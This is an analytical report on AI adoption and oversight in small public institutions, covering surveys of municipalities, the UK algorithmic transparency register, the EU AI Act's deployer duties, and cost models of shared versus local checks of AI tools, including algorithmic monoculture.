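The University of Pittsburgh's cyber policy institute and a training organisation for local officials ran a survey to reach places that other surveys miss. *AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did* (Silva, Schwanke and Ruff, 2026) describes the 35 replies, mostly from senior staff of Pennsylvania townships and boroughs with 5,000 to 20,000 residents. Two-thirds used generative AI for work at least monthly, mainly to write, summarise and take notes. More than a quarter used free personal accounts for work tasks. Most had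 no policy on generative AI, and over half of those without one said it would be valuable.

Thirty-five volunteers can't represent small-town America, and people who answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than their neighbours. Nearly 90% of Pennsylvania's municipalities have fewer than 10,000 residents, so many are smaller than the places that replied. Still, the Center for Policy Design and Governance's *What municipalities really want* also found widespread use of consumer AI tools in a survey of 52 New York municipal leaders, a large share of them from rural towns and villages.

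Half of the Pennsylvania respondents named lack of staff expertise as the biggest barrier to using AI responsibly, compared with 38% who named money. Asked what help they wanted, they put examples from neighbouring governments and basic training well ahead of written guidance, yet the coalition mainly produces documents. RAND similarly found that school principals turned to one another for advice more than to any official source. Governments adopting a template may also need help from someone who has already used it, perhaps from the nearest county or a state association.

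### The British register

The UK government published the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) in November 2021. A public body fills in a template explaining what an algorithmic tool does, why it uses the tool and how the tool affects decisions, and the record goes into a public repository. The standard was voluntary at first, but in February 2024 the government announced that central departments would have to use it. Other public bodies, including councils, are only encouraged to use it, although the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* says the government intends to extend the requirement over time.

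This allows a rare comparison between a mandate and free choice under one standard. The published totals combine departments' and councils' records, so the figures below cover the whole register.

| Date | Records published | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 6 | Calculated from Data in Government |
| January 2025 | 10 added in one day, including one from Sutton Council in London | PublicTechnology |
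| May 2025 | 59 | Data in Government |
| Spring 2026 | 125 | *Designing transparency for government AI* |

Two and a half years of voluntary use of the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) had produced six records. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports that 53 more appeared in the following year, after use became mandatory. PublicTechnology's *The previous government spent far too long concentrating on the doomsday scenarios* (2025) covered the January batch, which included Sutton's record of an algorithm that analyses sensor data. The council uses it to help people live independently for longer, according to Computer Weekly's *Transparency on public sector AI use fosters trust*.

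The best count for councils alone comes from London. Worthy, Horvath and colleagues (2026) searched official documents, news reports, surveys and freedom-of-information logs for the 32 boroughs, and found that only four had a record on the register nearly five years after it opened. They found far more than four uses of AI, with adult social care coming up 12 times, mostly for note-taking software, and housing seven times. They also quote a Local Government Association figure that around 70% of councils nationally use AI in frontline services. They see London as the easiest place to establish transparency, because its boroughs have experimented with algorithms for years under comparatively close scrutiny, so councils elsewhere may well have done less.

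The mandate therefore seems to have worked better than voluntary publication, but slowly. The government gave departments until the end of 2025, almost two years after it announced the requirement, to publish records of the tools they had identified by that March. *Designing transparency for government AI* says they met the deadline, which didn't apply to the many public bodies attached to departments. Because the deadline covered only identified tools, a department could meet it while leaving out tools it hadn't noticed or hadn't recognised as algorithms worth declaring. American federal inventories have the same weakness.

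The comparison is imperfect because departments are much larger than councils and answer to the ministers who set the rule. Departments' own history is stronger evidence. They ignored the standard almost as thoroughly as councils did while it was voluntary, and the register began to fill only when ministers made the standard mandatory. Some of the register's growth would probably have happened anyway as departments bought more AI.

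A London borough that isn't on the register may still be open about AI in other ways. Worthy and colleagues found that 11 boroughs had published a strategy or similar document and that eight had received freedom-of-information requests about AI, 61 in total. Only four had an oversight board, although London's office for technology and innovation recommends one. A resident who wants to know whether an algorithm affected a decision on their housing would have to look in a different place in each borough, and might find nothing.

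A record may offer only limited protection, because it describes a tool without testing it. The guidance also lets bodies withhold details that could harm law enforcement, commercial interests or public safety, or help people game the system. But a published record does give journalists and campaigners something specific to question. The Government Digital Service, which maintains the standard, assessed in March 2026 how far the records improve public understanding and trust, and said the work would inform future reporting (*Working in the open*).

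MHCLG Digital's *From engagement to delivery* (2026), a post from the ministry for local government, announced a government grant to the Local Government Association for an AI playbook and standard assessment templates. Councils would use the playbook to judge their own progress and learn from one another. This resembles the GovAI approach, but with national funding. As in the United States, no council will have to use the results.

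### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts duties on organisations that use AI systems, which it calls deployers, as well as on the companies that make them. Most of the deployers' duties concern "high-risk" uses listed in the law, including deciding who qualifies for public benefits, marking exams, choosing job applicants and prioritising emergency calls. Some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, have been illegal since February 2025.

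A city that deploys a high-risk system will have to follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to intervene. It will have to monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and stop using it and report the problem if it appears dangerous. It must also tell people when the system helps make a decision about them. Public authorities must register their use in an EU database, and may not use a system that its supplier should have registered but didn't. Police and migration authorities register in a section that the public can't see.

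Public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most of the listed systems. Suppose a city wants software to rank applications for housing support. It would have to write down:

1. how the software fits into its decisions on housing;
2. how long and how often it will use the software;
3. which groups of people the software is likely to affect;
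4. what specific harm those people could suffer, such as a wrongly low ranking for applicants with irregular incomes;
5. how staff will oversee it;
6. what the city will do if something goes wrong, including how applicants can complain.

The city must then notify the national supervisory authority of the result. It can rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, including one by the supplier, and build on the assessment that data protection law already requires. A small municipality could therefore reuse most of a larger one's work. Under these rules, cities could repeat the problem that Oskrochi and colleagues found in the NHS, where some organisations had copied safety cases without adapting them.

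The European duty is stronger than the NHS standard in one respect, because a European city has to notify an authority, whereas an NHS trust keeps its safety case and no inspector asks for it. But the Act does not require the authority to approve the assessment before the city goes ahead, and each country decides how far its own public bodies can be fined. The duty will also not cover many of the tools that councils use most, because software that only takes notes or prepares material for a human decision will often fall outside the high-risk category, unless it profiles people. The social care note-takers common in London would therefore probably not need a rights assessment.

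These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year to postpone them, partly because the technical standards that suppliers need were late. They now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Under the 2024 text, public authorities had until August 2030 to comply for high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin.

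No city has yet had to comply with the Act's duties for public deployers, so there is no evidence on whether those duties change what deployers do. Researchers could prepare for a fair test by recording now how European municipalities check their AI systems, then repeating the exercise after December 2027. The British register lacks an early count of the tools in use, so although researchers can follow its total over the years, they cannot tell what share of those tools its 125 records cover.

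## Why small institutions check less, and what sharing the work changes

Independent American hospitals test their predictive AI less thoroughly than hospitals in large systems, partly because their budgets are tight. But small institutions would check less even if every institution had the same budget per patient or pupil, because a thorough check costs roughly as much for 500 people as for 50,000. A simple model shows how large this effect can be and what happens when institutions share the work. Its costs and error rates are illustrative round numbers, not estimates.

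### Who finds a check worth the money

Suppose checking a tool properly costs a fixed amount F, however many people will use it, and the check is worth b for each user. An institution with n users gains from checking only if n × b is more than F. If F is $30,000 and b is $10, the threshold is 3,000 users. A school district with 20,000 pupils would get $200,000 worth of protection from the check, while a district with 800 pupils would get $8,000 worth. Counting only the benefit to its own users, the small district can be right to skip the check, even if it is careful in every other way.

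The value of b depends on the stakes. If a tool has a 5% chance of a serious defect that would cost each user $250 on average, and the check would catch it four times in five, b is 0.05 × $250 × 0.8 = $10. For a chatbot that talks to distressed children, b might be $50, which lowers the threshold to 600 users. For timetabling software, b might be $1, and only an institution with more than 30,000 users would run the check.

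Nobody knows F with much confidence. *Machine Learning in Health Care* puts the cost for one institution to develop, validate and integrate a tool that identifies patients at high risk of dialysis at $220,000. *Current challenges for global equity related to the implementation of artificial intelligence* cites a hospital platform that cost $1.7 million over five years for four tools, or $425,000 each, and mentions no full published analysis of the cost of each stage, from evaluation to monitoring. Both totals cover much more than checking, so they can't be used as values of F, but they suggest that $30,000 is a modest figure. Some of the cost also recurs every year, because a supplier can change its model and the institution then has to check again.

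If new policies have a fixed cost, bigger and richer states should introduce more of them. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, traced 602 state policies over seven decades and found no sign that a state's resources made it more likely to go first. This seems to count against the fixed-cost explanation. However, even the least populous state has more than half a million residents and a legislature that it pays for anyway, so every state may be well above the size at which fixed costs matter, while a clinic with one part-time IT worker is below it.

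Small institutions also have too few cases to learn much from their own data. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* found this problem alongside shortages of staff and money. Suppose a small hospital treats nine patients with sepsis in a year and tests a warning tool that should catch 60% of cases but catches only a third. By luck, the tool would catch five or more of the nine about one time in seven, and the hospital would think it worked roughly as promised. A hospital with 900 cases would almost certainly notice the shortfall. The same $30,000 therefore buys a worse check at the small hospital, which lowers b and raises the threshold further.

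### Splitting the bill

Suppose k institutions share one check. Each pays F/k, plus a local cost c for reading the results, adjusting the settings and trying the tool with its own users. The threshold falls to (F/k + c)/b. The table keeps F at $30,000 and b at $10.

| Institutions sharing | Threshold if c is $2,000 | Threshold if c is $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,700 users | 2,500 users |
| 10 | 500 users | 1,300 users |
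| 100 | 230 users | 1,030 users |
| No limit | 200 users | 1,000 users |

The first few partners account for most of the fall in the threshold. After that, the local cost matters far more than the number of partners, because the threshold can never fall below c/b. Sharing therefore works well for tasks like a security test, where each institution has little left to do. It helps less with a tool like the second version of Epic's sepsis model, which every hospital has to adjust and test on its own records.

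A shared programme can also reduce c by giving institutions the tools to check locally instead of a finished verdict. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* describes two American College of Radiology programmes that do this. One lets hospitals evaluate models on their own images and records, and the other monitors how well algorithms perform in real use. The hospital still has to supply the data and decide what to do about the results, but it doesn't have to build the software.

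The gain from sharing is much larger for small institutions as a group than for any one of them. Imagine 1,000 clinics with 500 users each. A clinic checking alone would spend $30,000 to gain $5,000, so none checks. Sharing one good check would be worth $5 million to the clinics together, or $3 million after each has spent $2,000 on local work.

Central government would do far better to pay for one check, or a few, and give everybody the results than to subsidize a check at each clinic. Wallace Oates proposed matching grants from central government as a remedy for spillovers, but here the grant would have to cover $25,000 of each clinic's $30,000 cost, and the government would pay $25 million for checks worth $5 million.

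### Why nobody goes first

Despite the savings, institutions often don't arrange to share the work themselves, because published results also help institutions that didn't pay for them.

Two hypothetical school districts each have 4,000 pupils, just above the size at which checking a tool is worth the cost. A district that checks the tool itself spends $30,000 and gains $40,000 of protection, so it is $10,000 better off. If the other district checks and publishes the results, the first needs to spend only $2,000 on local work and is $38,000 better off. Each would check if it were the only district, but with two, each would rather wait for the other to do it.

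If the two districts must decide at the same time without talking, neither can count on the other. In the equilibrium where both are guessing, each checks with a probability of about 26% ($10,000 divided by $38,000), which makes waiting and checking equally attractive. There is a 54% chance that neither checks. With ten such districts, each checks only about 3% of the time, and the chance that nobody checks rises to 71%.

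The game also has equilibria in which one district always pays and the rest rely on it. San José played roughly this role for the GovAI Coalition's templates. The arrangement works as long as the paying district's taxpayers accept it.

Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation*, modelled this incentive for governments trying out new policies. In the model, two regions each choose between a familiar policy, whose value they know, and an experimental one, whose value they can discover only by trying it. Results in one region help predict the likely results in the other, so each is tempted to let its neighbour experiment. A central government would count the benefit to both regions, but Strumpf assumes it must impose the same policy on both.

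Strumpf finds that the central government experiments more than local governments do when the regions are similar enough, and that its advantage grows with the number of regions. Local governments can do better when there are several new policies to try, because each learns more by testing something its neighbour isn't testing. For AI tools, this suggests central testing of a chatbot that every school uses in much the same way, and local trials where there are many rival products or very different pupils. But a central test need not have the handicap that Strumpf's central government has, because a ministry can test a product for everyone and still let each school decide whether to buy it.

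He also describes a charge that would correct the incentive. A region that sticks with the familiar policy while its neighbour experiments pays the neighbour a fixed sum. If the sum is right, the threat of paying is enough to produce the best amount of experimentation, and money need not change hands. A state could approximate this by charging every district a small fee and spending the money on whichever district tests a product for the others.

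Another way to stop free-riding is to show the results only to members who have paid. Mount Mansfield's school district pays a cooperative for this kind of help in watching its suppliers. But poorer districts may stay out, although letting them read the results would cost almost nothing.

Gilardi's argument implies that matching policies don't prove that governments copied one another. *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Ting and Carpenter, 2008) uses a similar model to show that governments that learn only from their own experience can produce much the same pattern of adoptions as governments that also learn from others. That pattern can include early and late adopters, clusters of neighbours and a slow start followed by a rush, according to *Innovation Choices and Diffusion Patterns* (Clouser McCann, 2014).

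She uses the model to identify some signs of learning. One is how governments drop a policy. If similar places drop it, even at different times, they have probably learned from one another, but if all kinds of places drop it in the same month, they are more likely to be reacting to the same event. A researcher could apply this test to AI tools by recording when institutions switch them off, which hardly anyone does now.

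Waiting for others to test can distort what gets tested as well as how much. *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) models districts that each choose which policy to try. They pick policies that suit their neighbours less, even when this leaves them somewhat worse off, so that the neighbours can't simply copy them and must run their own experiments. Few hospitals are likely to design their tests to be useless to others, but the model shows that a hospital has no reason to make its tests useful to them.

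Callander and Harstad's remedy is for the centre to let districts experiment first and then adopt one district's policy for everyone. Each district prefers its own policy to a neighbour's, so the districts compete to produce a success that the others would accept. An education department could try this by promising to adopt the best local test of AI tutors nationwide.

### One central review or a thousand local ones

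In the model so far, every check is equally reliable. Suppose instead that 1,000 clinics use the same tool, which has a dangerous defect. They could all rely on one central review with a 5% chance of missing the defect, or each clinic could do its own review with a 30% chance of missing it. It could also be that only 400 of the clinics review the tool.

| Arrangement | Clinics exposed on average | Range of likely results | Clinics that find the defect |
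|---|---|---|---|
| One central review | 50 | None or all 1,000 | None, if the review fails |
| All 1,000 review independently | 300 | About 270 to 330 | About 700 |
| Only 400 review | 720 | About 700 to 740 | About 280 |

On average, the central review is by far the safest arrangement. It would have to miss 72% of defects before it became worse than the third arrangement, which is closest to what usually happens. Anyone who wants to leave the checking to each clinic needs to account for this comparison, because 1,000 careful local reviews are not a realistic option.

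The central review protects every clinic 19 times out of 20 and exposes all 1,000 the other time, so the average of 50 exposed clinics never occurs. This matters when doubling the number of affected clinics more than doubles the harm. For example, if a records system fails in one hospital, ambulances can take patients to the next one, unless the same system has failed there too.

The arrangements also differ in who knows about the problem. After a failed central review, no clinic has found the defect, and the first sign of it may be an injured patient. In the third arrangement, about 280 clinics have found it. If they have a way to warn the rest, the number of exposed clinics falls from 720 to 360 when half of them act on the warning, and to zero when all do. Without a reporting channel, each of the 280 stops using the tool without warning the other 720, which keep using it. A clinic might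 also keep quiet because it fears blame, which is why the Joint Commission suggests confidential reporting.

A few independent reviews are enough if institutions share the results. Three reviewers who each miss the defect 30% of the time will all miss it 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 5% for the central review. At $30,000 each, their reviews cost $90,000, while 1,000 local reviews cost $30 million. Adding these three reviews to the central review would lower the chance that everyone misses the defect to about one in 740.

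More reviewers also produce more false alarms. If each review has a 2% chance of condemning a sound tool, 400 reviews of sound tools will produce about eight false reports, and clinics that switched off a tool after every report would stop using sound tools. Somebody has to investigate the reports before passing them on, so a reporting channel needs paid staff as well as a web form.

### When a thousand reviews are really one

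All of this depends on the reviewers making unrelated mistakes. Suppose instead that the 1,000 clinics all base their reviews on the same test report from the supplier, which misses the defect 30% of the time. The average number exposed is still 300, but now either every clinic finds the defect or none does. The same is true of a central review, but this failure is six times as likely. When it happens, no clinic can warn the others. Many of Ontario's school boards were in this position when they relied on PowerSchool's statements about its security certifications.

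To find the problem, an auditor would have to ask where the evidence in each review came from. Counting completed reviews would not reveal it, since 1,000 clinics would have 1,000 reviews.

Computer scientists call the reliance of many decision-makers on the same algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with a crop that one disease can wipe out. The usual worry is a sudden shock that the algorithm can't handle. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can do harm without any shock, even when it is more accurate than the people it replaces.

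In one hiring model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in a random order, and each hires the highest candidate on its list who is still available.

Suppose two firms hire in turn from the same algorithm's ranking of candidates, which correctly puts the best first but wrongly puts the third-best second. They hire the best and the third-best. If the second firm had made its own ranking, it would have had a fair chance of spotting the second-best. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, under two conditions that common ranking models meet, there is always some algorithm, more accurate than the human evaluators, that both firms would rationally choose even though they would hire better people overall if neither used it.

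The result does not hold for every algorithm, since a perfect ranking would give the two firms the two best candidates. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. The theorem doesn't apply directly to clinics that check software, because they are not competing for the same candidates. But a second opinion is still valuable to them, because a clinic's own rough test can add more to what everyone knows than another reading of the supplier's excellent test.

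Buying from different suppliers may not restore independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but more accurate models also shared more errors with one another, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

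Random picking is a low baseline for agreement, because a tempting wrong answer will fool people independently of one another. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the more general point that the amount of monoculture researchers find depends on what they count as independence and on which models and questions they compare. The 60% figure may therefore overstate how much the models have in common beyond the difficulty of the questions.

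Kim and colleagues also found that an AI model used to check other models overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct. Automated checking is attractive to a small clinic or school because it reduces F, but some of the saving comes from giving up an independent opinion. A nurse or teacher could mark a few dozen answers to find out how far to trust the automatic marks.

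### Local fit, values and capture

The comparison of 1,000 clinics assumed that a defect is the same everywhere, which is reasonable for a security hole but much less so for a prediction. *Machine Learning in Health Care* describes a model for *Clostridium difficile*, a bowel infection that often spreads in hospitals, at two academic medical centres. Some of the strongest risk factors at one centre were protective at the other. No central review could give a single verdict on such a tool, and a warning from one centre might be wrong for the other. For tools like this, the local cost c covers a separate test that only the hospital can do.

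The model also assumes that everyone agrees about what counts as harm. Two school boards could learn from the same accurate report that pupils using a chatbot finish more homework but attempt fewer problems alone, and still reach opposite decisions. Sharing the report saves both boards money but does not resolve their disagreement. In such disagreements, the case for local discretion does not depend on who is better at testing.

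Values can also stop results from spreading. In *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion*, Volden, Butler and colleagues (2017) described other cities' zoning and home foreclosure policies to American municipal officials and offered them the chance to learn more. Officials who were ideologically opposed to a policy were less willing to do so. DellaVigna and Kim found that American states mostly followed nearby states from the 1950s to the 1990s, but that since 2000 the best predictor of whether a state adopts a policy has been whether states controlled by the same party already have it. If AI in schools becomes a partisan issue, a warning from a Democratic city may have little influence in a Republican county, even if it is based on a good test. Partisanship is probably less of an obstacle to sharing findings about security faults and medical errors than to sharing rules about pupils.

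Finally, outside pressure could raise the central reviewer's 5% miss rate. Suppliers lobby reviewers and sometimes pay them, and ministers who have announced a product want it to pass. FedRAMP's reviewers authorised Microsoft's GCC High with their doubts unresolved, partly because so many agencies already depended on it. If such pressure raised the miss rate from 5% to 30%, central review would expose 300 of the 1,000 clinics on average, the same as independent local reviews, but a single miss would still expose all of them at once.

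Local reviewers face pressure too, but a supplier would have to persuade hundreds of them separately. A captured central body may also be slow to admit a mistake, and it can withhold clinics' reports if they all have to go through the office that approved the tool. If clinics can publish what they find without the reviewer's permission, 280 of them can contradict a bad approval.
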